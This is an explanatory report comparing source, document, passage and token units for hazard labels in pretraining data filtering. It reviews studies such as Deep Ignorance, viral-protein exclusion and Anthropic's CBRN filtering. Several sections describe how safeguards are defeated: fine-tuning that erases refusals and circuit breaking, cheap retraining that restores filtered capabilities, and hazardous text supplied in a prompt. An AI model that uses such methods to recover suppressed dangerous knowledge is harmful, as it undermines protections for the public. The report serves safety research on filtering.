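# Sources, Documents or Passages: Choosing the Unit for Hazard Labels in Pretraining Data

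## What a hazard label is and what it can be attached to

Pretraining is the stage at which a developer trains a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a body of text called the corpus. The model picks up most of its general knowledge at this stage. Modern corpora run to trillions of tokens (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, *The Common Pile v0.1*, 2025), and some of that text contains knowledge that the developer does not want the model to learn, such as knowledge useful for building biological or chemical weapons. Pretraining data filtering finds such text and keeps it out of training. To filter, the developer attaches hazard labels, which mark pieces of text as containing this unwanted knowledge. The size of the piece that a label marks is the label's granularity.

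A developer could instead train on everything and suppress the dangerous part afterwards, by teaching the model to refuse or by "unlearning" methods that disturb its internal representation of the topic. But suppressed knowledge tends to come back when the model is fine-tuned, i.e. trained a little further, and anyone who has its weights, the numbers that training produces, can do this with text of their own choosing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that such tampering undid earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, whereas models that had never trained on the flagged text substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and some 300 million tokens. Filtering at any granularity still leaves a model able to use hazardous text that a user or a search tool gives it.

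### Four units, followed through one thesis

A hypothetical doctoral thesis in veterinary microbiology is 80,000 tokens long and has eight chapters of equal length. Nearly all of it is literature review, field data and statistics. But 1,200 tokens in the fifth chapter describe laboratory work that the developer has decided the model should not learn, and a 40-token sentence in the last chapter restates the main result of that work. A university's online repository holds this thesis and 4,999 others.

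A label can attach to a source, which is a whole website, journal, publisher or dataset that supplies many documents. If a developer drops a repository because of its label, they also lose an eight-chapter thesis stored there, even though nobody has judged the thesis. A document label attaches to one record in the corpus, such as a web page, paper or book. A person or program has to judge the thesis itself, and the label covers all eight chapters. A passage label (some papers write "span") covers a continuous stretch of text within a document, from a phrase to a chapter, so it might cover one section of chapter five. With token labels, the labeller decides about each token separately. In practice, neighbouring token labels tend to form passages. For example, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, wanted the whole phrase "insert the catheter" to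 count as medical, not just the word "catheter".

Developers normally exclude a source or document that is labelled hazardous. When the label covers only a passage or token, the rest of the document stays in the corpus, and the developer also has to decide what to do with the labelled text. Redaction means hiding, cutting or rewriting a hazardous passage while keeping the rest of the document. Two forms of redaction work on tokens. With loss masking, the model still processes the labelled tokens as context for what follows but is not trained to predict them. Token removal replaces each labelled token with a placeholder, so the model neither sees the token nor learns to predict it.

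The choice of unit is separate from the choice of detection method. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, sort pretraining filters into rules of thumb (lists of web domains, keyword matching), filters built on a trained model, and opaque filters that rely on a company's policy or an outside moderation service. The two most important tools for hazard labels are the blocklist, a list of terms or web domains whose presence triggers removal or closer review, and the classifier, a trained model that scores how likely text is to be hazardous. Either can be applied to several units. The text removed can also differ in size from the evidence that triggers its removal. *Voltic* (2026), a paper on memory in language models, describes a filter that keeps test questions out of training data by rejecting any document that shares even one run of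 13 words with a test prompt. Many hazard filters likewise remove a whole document because of a few words.

### How text becomes a document

Of the four units the document sounds the most natural, and its size depends heavily on how engineers happened to prepare the data.

The Common Pile, an openly licensed corpus that Kandpal and colleagues assembled from 30 sources, includes text extracted from publicly crawled web pages, research papers as PDF text or LaTeX source, scanned books, open textbooks, video transcripts, court decisions, and forum questions with their answers. For each kind of material, someone has to decide where one document ends and the next begins, and conventions differ. The Pile, an older corpus, holds full articles from PubMed Central and abstracts from PubMed as separate components, so a medical document may be a whole paper or only an abstract. Based on the counts and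 sizes in the *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), the average document is roughly 4 kilobytes when it is a web page, 31 when it is a PubMed Central article, and 550 when it is a book in the Pile's largest book collection.

The spread is even wider when measured in tokens. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, surveyed thirteen public corpora and found a median document of 244 tokens in C4, a widely used web corpus, against 1,230 in a collection of PDFs, 77,297 in the books portion of the Dolma corpus and 135,399 in a set of library scans of books from before 1929. One "document" among those scans, a set of bound volumes that the pipeline had stored as a single record, ran to almost eight million tokens. These medians deserve some caution because Freeburg, an independent researcher, could not regenerate the figures for seven of the thirteen corpora, as the original run had kept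 no record of its sampling, and the pre-1929 figure rests on only 267 documents. The sampling method can also change the result substantially. For British parliamentary debates, reading from the start of a file instead of sampling at random gave a median almost eight times lower. Even errors of that size would not close the gap between web pages and books.

Preparation also changes what a document contains. C4 includes only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, a rule that, as Freeburg points out, removed the headings. A program could not find the laboratory section of a thesis by its heading in text filtered this way. Other developers chose their extraction tools for speed or for the amount of text they yielded, and none of these choices had anything to do with where a hazard label might later go.

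Engineers then divide the text again, because models train on sequences of fixed length. They select documents and pack them into chunks of that length, a procedure that *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) sets out formally. Its baseline method draws documents at random from the whole corpus, so one chunk can hold pieces of quite different sources. Long works are split across several chunks. At 8,192 tokens, the length Meta used for most of the training of Llama 3, *Moby-Dick* is split into 35 fragments, by Freeburg's count. The invented thesis would be split into about ten, and the hazardous stretch in chapter five might fall inside one of them or straddle two.

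Developers also choose whether training separates one document from the next. *Voltic* ends each document with a special token and confines the model's attention to the current document. DeepSeek-V3's developers packed documents together without such a barrier, so the end of one text served as context for the start of an unrelated one. Some developers routinely give the model long works whole or nearly whole only in a late and comparatively small stage of training, with sequences of about 65,536 tokens.

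Some pipelines permanently split long documents into chunks. Once its budget for long texts is full, the pipeline for *ModernELECTRA* (2026), a small text-encoding model, splits the remaining long documents into separate chunks of at most 2,048 or 512 tokens and discards any chunk shorter than half the limit. Each stored row is then "one document (or chunk)". A hazard filter that runs before this step gives a whole thesis one label, while the same filter run afterwards labels individual passages. Two developers who both report "document-level filtering" may therefore be labelling different units of text, so a comparison between them needs to state the length of the records and when in the pipeline the filter ran.

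### Counting what a label removes and what it leaves

Four quantities describe how well a set of labels performs. Precision is the share of the removed text that was hazardous. Recall is the share of the hazardous text that the filter removed. Collateral loss is the harmless text removed because it shares a labelled unit with hazardous text, and leftover hazard is the hazardous text that remains after filtering. Removed text here includes text that redaction hides. All four quantities need to be counted in tokens, because a count of documents treats a 244-token web page and a 77,297-token book as equal losses and cannot record the removal of part of a document.

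The table applies these measures to the thesis. The figures are invented and assume that it is the only hazardous thesis in the repository, that all 5,000 theses are the same length, and that a few of the finer labels are wrong.

| Unit that carries the label | Tokens removed | Precision | Recall | Collateral loss (tokens) | Leftover hazard (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: the repository | 400,000,000 | 0.0003% | 100% | 399,998,760 | 0 |
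| Document: the thesis stored whole | 80,000 | 1.6% | 100% | 78,760 | 0 |
| Document: the thesis stored by chapter, chapter five labelled | 10,000 | 12% | 97% | 8,800 | 40 |
| Passage: one section of chapter five | 1,500 | 80% | 97% | 300 | 40 |
| Token: individual tokens in chapter five | 1,150 | 96% | 89% | 50 | 140 |

The second and third rows use the same filter policy and differ only in how the thesis is stored. Splitting it by chapter keeps about 70,000 harmless tokens in the data, but the filter then misses the sentence in the last chapter.

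The perfect recall in the second row also depends on the filter flagging the thesis. Only 1.6% of the thesis's tokens are hazardous, so a classifier that scores the text as a whole could well pass it. Recall would then be zero, and all 1,240 hazardous tokens would stay in the data. Errors are more concentrated in this way with coarse labels than with fine ones. At any granularity, developers can lower the score at which the classifier flags a text, which raises recall but usually lowers precision. These measures also don't account for how much each token matters. The 40 leftover tokens might be useless without the rest of chapter five, or they might be the most useful part.

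### Forget and retain domains, and the use of stand-ins

The forget domain is the knowledge that a developer wants the filter to keep out, and the retain domain is the knowledge that the developer wants to preserve. The part of the retain domain that is hard to preserve is closely related to the forget domain, as ordinary microbiology is to hazardous microbiology. Experimenters test a filter on both domains. Some also report a compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by the training compute an unfiltered model needs to match it in the forget domain. A slowdown of 100 means that the unfiltered model needs a hundredth of the compute.

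Most published experiments use proxy knowledge as the forget domain instead of truly hazardous knowledge. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, and O'Brien and colleagues measured their models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to be related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. One reason for using proxies is that a small research model would fail at dangerous tasks with or without a filter, so the experiment would show no effect of filtering. Even a fairly small model, however, learns enough medicine for its removal to be measurable. Another reason is that a list of labelled passages on a real hazard would be a convenient guide to it. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered documents as a precaution, even though the documents concerned only proxy knowledge.

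Medical text is an imperfect stand-in for hazardous text because it is everywhere on the web, in news stories, recipes and personal blogs, while O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge of the unwanted kind comes from a small subset of documents. Findings on how medical text is scattered through a corpus may therefore transfer poorly to real hazards. Findings on how a gap in a document affects a model arguably transfer better, since they depend less on the subject. Stand-ins also let researchers avoid deciding what counts as hazardous. *Deep Ignorance* explicitly took an existing benchmark as its target and did not try to define hazardous content. A developer who labels real text, however, has to decide what is hazardous, and will meet more borderline cases as the unit gets finer.

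### Three positions and what divides them

Supporters of source labels argue that hazardous knowledge is concentrated in sources a developer can identify, and that excluding those sources entirely is safer than relying on a classifier to judge each text. Supporters of document labels argue that it is practical to filter every record on its own content, with tolerable numbers of false positives and false negatives. Supporters of passage and token labels reply that hazardous text is often a small part of a useful work, and that developers should remove only that part.

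Much of the disagreement is factual. The first question is how hazardous text is spread through long works. If it sits in a few compact sections, as in the thesis, passage labels save a lot of harmless text, but if it runs through every chapter, the developer loses little by dropping the whole work. The second is whether models can learn from fragments. A filter that leaves one hazardous sentence in a thousand is good enough if a model needs the full account to acquire the capability, but it may have failed if models can piece the account together from scattered remarks across many documents. The third is how redaction affects the model, which might learn to fill the gaps from the surrounding text or lose some of its competence in the neighbouring retain domain. The last is whether fine labels are reliable and practical. A corpus of trillions of tokens needs a labeller that uses little compute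 on each token, and the labeller's mistakes fall inside documents that the developer has already decided to keep.

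## The case for excluding whole sources

A developer who excludes whole sources judges each website, journal or dataset once, and that decision covers every document from it. The developer therefore does not need a labeller that can read a corpus of trillions of tokens. In the case of the hypothetical repository of theses, one decision covers 400 million tokens.

Excluding whole sources takes little effort, but supporters have a better argument, which is that it avoids errors made by finer filters. Dropping the repository removes every hazardous sentence in the veterinary thesis, including any that a document or passage filter would have missed. It also removes badly scanned pages, garbled tables and text in languages that the classifier handles poorly. A line of research usually produces several papers, their supplements and some published correspondence, often in the same few places. A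 filter that judges each item alone may pass material that is hazardous in combination, but a developer who drops the whole journal does not have to work out which combinations matter.

A source list is also easier to audit. It is short enough for an outsider to read, and anyone with the list and the corpus can check whether the developer applied it. Checking a classifier's decisions requires the classifier, its threshold and the exact text it scored. Publishing a source list is also less risky, because a list of journals or subject categories reveals much less than a set of labelled passages. A list of obscure websites with the worst material would still show readers where to find it, so a developer might reasonably share that list only with an auditor.

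### How the exclusion works

A web crawler saves each page with its address. To apply a domain blocklist, the pipeline reduces the address to its domain, the part that identifies the site, and looks that up in the list. It discards any page that matches, ideally before extracting the text. This takes one lookup per page, however long the page is. The developer chooses how much of the address to match. An entry for a university's whole domain removes every department's pages and the student newspaper, while an entry for the subdomain of its thesis repository removes only the theses.

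Exclusion by metadata applies the same idea to other information stored with a record, such as the journal, the publisher, a subject heading or the organism a genetic sequence came from. The developer drops every record whose field holds a listed value or one of its subcategories. If the repository records each author's department, the developer could drop the veterinary microbiology theses and keep the rest.

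Both methods need accurate metadata that is still attached to the text when the filter runs. If a corpus arrives as plain text without addresses, the filter has nothing to match. The filter also misses copies of a paper from an excluded journal, such as one on the author's home page, because they have different addresses.

Developers do use such lists, though mostly for other purposes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on that model family, describes filters against websites likely to hold unsafe content or a lot of personal information, domains ranked harmful under Meta's safety standards, and known adult sites. These categories cover disreputable parts of the web and don't single out weapons-relevant science, whereas a hazard list might have to include respectable journals. Wang and colleagues call the domain blocklist an efficient first safeguard but warn that blocklists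 and keyword matching may exclude a lot of data by accident. Source lists are also only one of several filtering methods. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a survey of 55 technical reports on language models, distinguishes eight types of strategy for filtering harmful content.

The audit that supporters promise has not always been possible. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on the Dolma corpus, points out that for Llama 2, Meta reported excluding certain sites with large amounts of personal information but did not disclose which ones.

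### Viral proteins, excluded by category

Developers of biological models have gone further than developers of text models in excluding data by category. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins, and Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans). Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and academic partners, ran a controlled test of the method in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with and without viral proteins and then tried to undo the exclusion.

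Their models use the design of ESM-2, which learns by predicting hidden amino acids in a protein from the rest, much as a text model learns from words. The corpus held about 49.5 million sequences, each with an identifier that places its organism in a public taxonomy. To exclude viruses, the researchers dropped every record whose identifier fell on the viral branch, without inspecting the sequence. This removed 0.88% of the entries. Two narrower filters used a database of viruses and their hosts. One removed virus families that infect eukaryotes (0.26% of entries), and the other removed families that infect humans (0.11%). The widest filter removed 4.8% of entries by dropping all viruses and any sequence that closely resembled a viral one. Finding those similar sequences does require reading the data.

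Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes and tested them on three tasks. The first was predicting hidden amino acids, with error measured as cross-entropy in nats. The second was ranking mutations by their effect on a protein, scored by correlation with laboratory measurements. The third tested whether a simple probe could read from the model's internals which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. The table shows how the filter that removed all viruses changed performance on viral proteins, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. The last column gives the computing cost, in dollars at the study's rates, of restoring performance on the first task after the widest filter.

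| Parameters | Added error on hidden amino acids (nats) | Change in mutation correlation | Change in contact precision (percentage points) | Cost of recovery (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | no material loss | under 0.15 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | no material loss | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.6 | 1.0–1.5 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 | 14–15 |
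| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 | 47–79 |

An added error of 0.173 nats means the filtered model gives the correct amino acid a probability about 16% lower, on a geometric average, than the unfiltered model does. The mutation results are statistically significant only for the two largest models. The damage grows with model size because filtered models improve more slowly on viral proteins than unfiltered models do. Between the smallest and largest models, the filtered series achieved 36% of the unfiltered series' gain in ranking viral mutations, with a confidence interval of 13% to 60%.

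Filtering hardly reduced performance on non-viral proteins. Error on hidden amino acids stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered models at every size. The filtered series achieved 99% of the gain in ranking non-viral mutations, and its contact precision at 3 billion parameters rose by 0.6 percentage points.

The results also bear on the claim that related material should be removed together. At 35 million parameters, removing the lookalike sequences as well as the viruses made no detectable difference to the error on viral proteins. At 3 billion, it added 0.086 nats to the 0.173-nat increase from removing the viruses alone. A larger model apparently learns more from related material, so its developer has more reason to remove it.

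However, the added error was not concentrated in the most hazardous viruses. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses alone accounted for about 77.5% of the added error among families with enough test sequences. At 650 million parameters, the added error was 0.070 nats for proteins from pathogens on official biosecurity control lists, compared with 0.361 for other viruses that infect humans. A developer who excludes a category has much less control over which abilities the model loses than over which records it trains on.

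The exclusion was also cheap to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues continued training the filtered models on the withheld viral sequences, and the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip. Filtering had most damaged performance on human-infecting viruses outside the control lists, yet this was among the quickest to recover. On these viruses, the 650-million-parameter model had caught up with its unfiltered counterpart by the first measurement, at a cost of about two dollars at most. Recovery slightly worsened performance on non-viral proteins. The researchers conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data. Scale, an AI data company, and several research partners had already reported that harmful knowledge may persist inside filtered biological models and that common techniques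 can recover it.

This seems to conflict with the tamper resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found in filtered text models, but much of the difference comes from how the two studies express the result. The largest protein model needed roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens to recover, more than the 300 million or so that O'Brien and colleagues used. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter text model would cost about 50 dollars if the attacker already had suitable text, so resistance that looks substantial in training steps can be inexpensive to overcome. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes such filtering of biological models as a way to slow or deter misuse, not block it outright.

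The experiment is limited because Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, used a model design that is relatively weak on viruses even without filtering, and measured skill at prediction tasks rather than the ability to cause harm.

### Restricting the data at its origin

The recovery took few resources partly because the withheld sequences are public. Eight months earlier, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a paper in *Science*, had proposed limiting access to a narrow set of pathogen data and keeping most biological data open. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author, is concerned about specialised biological models, not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT or Claude, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

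The unit in this proposal is a type of data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a companion preprint by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels based on what an AI system could learn from the data. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The higher levels run from data that would teach a model the general patterns of certain viruses to data on variants more dangerous than those found in nature. A level applies to, for example, annotated sequences from particular virus families, wherever they are stored, so the scheme resembles exclusion by metadata more than a domain blocklist. It gives a developer no way to label a paper or a passage. It also focuses on new data that developers generally can't get yet, so it does little about text already on the web.

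The preprint assumes that data mostly enables capabilities close to its own content, and acknowledges that its levels would need revising if models could generalise from less specific data. Maiwald and colleagues offer some support for this assumption. When they removed only some virus families from the training data of their 650-million-parameter model, its performance on the remaining families changed little.

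### From proteins to text

Protein data suits exclusion by category unusually well. Each record holds one protein and carries a curated identifier, so its category is a much better guide to its content than a journal's name is to the content of any one paper. The researchers also dropped individual records by category, so they never had to discard a whole database because some of its entries were viral. The study is therefore evidence for exclusion by metadata, but only indirect evidence for dropping a whole website or publisher.

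The finding that non-viral performance survived needs similar care. The forget domain was all viral proteins, including those of viruses that infect only bacteria, and the retain domain was everything else. A developer of a text model would want to keep most of virology and lose a small part of it. The two narrower filters were closer to this, and at 650 million parameters they mostly harmed only the virus families they removed. But a virus family is a well-defined category, whereas hazardous and harmless papers on the same virus may have identical subject headings. The effect's growth with model size is more likely to apply to text, since Rathi and Radford found the same pattern when they filtered medical text. The measured effort of recovery may not apply, because it leaves out the work of finding and preparing the withheld data. Protein sequences are in public databases, but hazardous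 text may be scattered or hard to recognise.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) provide earlier evidence on text in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They sorted the sources of the Pile into nine groups, such as books, legal texts, PubMed and Common Crawl (a general scrape of the web), and trained nine models of 1.5 billion parameters, each without one group. They then fine-tuned every model to answer questions and tested it on 27 question sets from different fields.

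Removing PubMed, 15% of the data, lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8% relative to the model trained on the full Pile. This result supports source exclusion, but removing the academic sources, 13% of the data, raised scores on academic questions by 2.2%. Removing Common Crawl lowered academic scores by 5.9% and biomedical scores by 4.6%, nearly as much as removing PubMed did. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the general web and books cover so many topics that some academic information remains after the academic sources are removed.

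Their questions may have been too easy to settle the matter for hazardous knowledge. The researchers say the tests required no more scientific rigour than Wikipedia and the web provide, so a model could do well on them without having read a research paper. Precise laboratory knowledge may be much rarer outside specialist sources. The models were also small by current standards. Later experiments on hazard filtering in text, including those of O'Brien and colleagues and of Rathi and Radford, filtered by document or token, while work on excluding data by category continued in biology.

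### Mixed journals and repeated knowledge

Critics object that a microbiology journal may publish a few hazardous papers among thousands on ordinary infections, and a developer who drops the journal loses them all. Supporters can reply that metadata often allows a narrower cut, by section or subject heading. They can also argue that the harmless knowledge is replaceable, because textbooks, encyclopaedias and news sites cover much of it. The academic result of Longpre and colleagues fits this argument, but their PubMed result does not. The loss there was in biomedicine, the field closest to the excluded text and probably the one that a developer filtering biological hazards would most want to protect. Longpre and colleagues advise developers not to omit any source if they want a model with broad abilities.

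If ordinary academic knowledge reaches the model through sources left in the corpus, as the argument from replaceable knowledge holds, hazardous knowledge may do so too, because copies, reviews and forum discussions repeat what journals publish. Even among the protein models, some of the lost ability came back through data that the filter allowed. Maiwald and colleagues took their largest model with the widest filter and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved after the same training, so the filtered one remained behind.

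Supporters have to claim, then, that hazardous knowledge is more concentrated than ordinary knowledge, so that excluding a few sources removes most of it while the harmless material remains available elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues suspect something similar about precise scientific knowledge. If they are right, a short list of sources would be a strong filter. If hazardous passages turn up regularly on the general web, the developer cannot solve the problem by excluding more sources, because a general model needs the web more than any other source. Removing Common Crawl lowered the performance of Longpre and colleagues' models by 4.8% on average across all questions, more than removing any other group did. A developer could exclude the sources where hazardous material is most concentrated and judge the remaining documents one by one, but would then be relying on a classifier again.

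A direct comparison would apply source exclusion and document filtering to the same corpus, remove the same number of tokens with each, and test the resulting models on the same forget and retain domains. Neither Maiwald and colleagues nor Longpre and colleagues did this for hazardous knowledge. Longpre and colleagues came closest because they also tested document filters, but those filters targeted toxic language and low quality. Dropping the most toxic 14% of documents lowered average question-answering scores by 1.2%, while dropping all books, only 7% of the data, lowered them by 2.7%. Because the documents came from C4 and the books from the Pile, this difference is not clear evidence in favour of document labels.

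## The case for judging each document

A developer who keeps the general web in the corpus still has to sort it, and supporters of document labels would sort it one document at a time. They think a document is the smallest unit that a labeller can reliably understand. People write a paper, a web page or a lecture as a whole, and the same sentence about growing a microbe could come from a food-safety manual or from a more dangerous text. Someone who has the whole text can usually tell which. A labeller who saw only the 40-token sentence in the last chapter of the veterinary thesis might well pass it, but one who had also read chapter five would not. Dropping the thesis removes both the sentence and chapter five.

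Document labels are also fairly easy to collect. The labeller gives one yes-or-no answer per document and doesn't have to mark where the hazardous part begins and ends. Research databases already sort papers by subject, so a developer can start with thousands of rough labels made for other purposes. Removing the whole document also avoids leaving a gap in the text that the model might draw inferences from.

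Supporters can also point to a full public test. O'Brien and colleagues built a document filter, ran it over a corpus of more than 400 million documents and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on what was left. The other open studies of safety filtering that they cite used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

*Deep Ignorance* filters documents in two stages. The first takes little compute and checks every document, and the second checks the few that look suspicious more carefully. Both stages depend on a collection of 24,453 biology papers that the makers of WMDP, the benchmark that includes WMDP-Bio, assembled as examples of the knowledge to remove. A companion collection has 66,360 papers on general biology.

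The first stage is a blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose language model, read the papers in the first collection and pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. (The main text mentions all 24,453 papers, but according to the appendix, the terms came from the 15,231 set aside for training.) The same model then checked whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. To remove terms common in general biology, the researchers also kept only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in the first collection. This left 6,178 terms. Many are still ordinary, and a random sample includes "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics".

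A program then searches each document for these terms. If it finds fewer than two, the document stays in the corpus without further checks. This happened to 91.58% of the documents in the main training corpus. The search needs no AI chips, and the developer can split it across all available ordinary processors.

In the second stage, a classifier scores the documents that contained two or more blocklist terms. O'Brien and colleagues used ModernBERT-Large, a small model that reads text but does not write it, and trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. About 74,000 were papers from the two collections. Hazardous knowledge also appears on the web in lectures, news articles and exam questions, so the researchers had a language model rewrite papers in those three forms. This added about 64,000 examples, each with the label of the original paper. Reusing labels this way suits document labels well,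 because passage labels would have required finding the passages again in every new version. The remaining 60,000 or so labels came mostly from Llama 3.3 70B, which judged web pages that the blocklist had caught.

O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so the pipeline rejected a document if the classifier gave it more than about a 1% chance of containing a problem. Because ModernBERT can process only 8,192 tokens at a time, the pipeline scored longer documents in chunks and rejected the whole document if any chunk exceeded the threshold.

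Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much compute as training the language model. About half of that went to generating the rewritten examples. Running the classifier over the suspicious documents took about 0.25% of the language model's training compute. The total is low because the blocklist lets the classifier skip more than 90% of the corpus, and a similar arrangement might make finer labels practical too.

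### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included more science and more worked questions. Their "strong" filter uses only the blocklist and rejects every document with two or more terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage, or about 35 million, and 9.36% in the late stage. The "weak" filter uses the same rule in the main stage but adds the classifier in the late stage, where it removed 4.96%. The 0.83% figure for added compute is for a set-up that used the classifier in both stages, so it does not apply to the filter that removed 8.42%. All models trained on 550 billion tokens in total, so the filtered models saw some data twice to make up for what was removed.

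The researchers tested hazardous knowledge in two ways, both based on WMDP-Bio. The multiple-choice test gives the model a question with four possible answers. A model can score 46% on the original benchmark by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. The fill-in test gives the model only the question, and the researchers check which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests. The table gives accuracy in percent. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects, and the last column averages it with three tests of common sense and reading.

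| Filter in main stage | Filter in late stage | Multiple choice | Fill-in | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Blocklist (strong filter) | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist (weak filter) | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
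| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

On the fill-in test, every filtered model scored close to chance. Filtering appeared less effective on the multiple-choice test, where the unfiltered model beat chance by 18 points and the weak-filter model by 9. Some of the remaining advantage may be skill at eliminating implausible answers, which the model can't use on the fill-in test, but some may be real knowledge that got past the filter or that the model worked out from ordinary biology.

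General ability barely changed. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter hardly lowered it. The score on one reading test rose by 7 points under the weak filter, which is hard to explain by the removal of virology papers. If scores can move that far for unrelated reasons, a change of a point or two probably means little.

These results come with two qualifications. First, the filter was built with unusually good information about the test, because the papers that supplied its terms and training examples include the ones experts used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. A developer working on a real hazard has no such guide to what matters. Second, the test of harmless biology didn't cover the neighbouring knowledge that a developer would most want to keep. O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions but left out its virology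 and medical genetics questions, because they overlapped too much with the hazardous topics.

### Retraining and supplied text

The most striking result for supporters of filtering is the filtered models' resistance to retraining. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the finished models on the papers that the WMDP makers had collected, and report that the filtered models improved but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model. They also tried circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic. Its effect soon wore off under the same retraining. It also wore off when they trained the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats, whereas the filtered models learned nothing hazardous from those articles.

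This attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and the researchers admit that 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens is not much. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand. The researchers put more weight on the difficulty of finding the text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

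Filtering did much less to stop a model from using hazardous text supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the hazardous collection. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. An open model with a search tool could therefore recover much of what filtering removed, as long as the material is easy to find. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model kept it from using the abstracts this way, but combining the abstracts with retraining defeated every defence the researchers tried.

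The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could train one filtered model and give only vetted scientists access to a database of the missing knowledge.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on a wider range of hazards. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Their unit was also the document. They trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data.

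Chen and colleagues compared six ways of scoring a document. One was a small language model fine-tuned on examples of harmful and harmless text. Another used a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to flag whatever matched a written description of the forbidden content. Two methods compared an ordinary model with one that had been exposed to harmful documents, on the theory that text the second model predicts much better is probably harmful. The two methods that needed the least computation were a simple statistical classifier based on pairs of words and a search for the names of dangerous substances and similar terms.

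They had no labeled documents on which to compare these methods, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. Its answers to ordinary science questions served as harmless documents, and a version without refusal training answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. On this artificial test the large model did best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Scanning a whole corpus with the large model would have been too expensive, so they used the small one for the main scan.

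Chen and colleagues also tried a two-step filter in which the large model helped the small one. This filter had better test scores, but a language model trained on its output did slightly better on harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. This result weakens the claim that document labels are easy to get. Some labels are, but a classifier can score very well on them and then fail on the corpus. Most developers facing a new hazard won't have thousands of papers chosen by experts, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

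The small classifier alone gave the best results. At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). They call this a 33% reduction because the model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics or ordinary chemistry and biology, though the mathematics results were noisy. They chose the threshold after seeing results for several, so it may look slightly better than one fixed in advance would.

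The effect is real but modest, and two-thirds of the measured advantage remained. It is hard to tell whether this is because the filter missed hazardous documents or because general science knowledge raises test scores, since Chen and colleagues describe the model's size only as "medium" and don't report the share of documents removed. They also left retraining attacks to future work.

### What developers disclose about their unit

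Chen and colleagues name the document as their unit, but they describe an experiment and do not say whether Anthropic trains any released Claude model this way. In other public statements, developers tend to say only that a filter exists.

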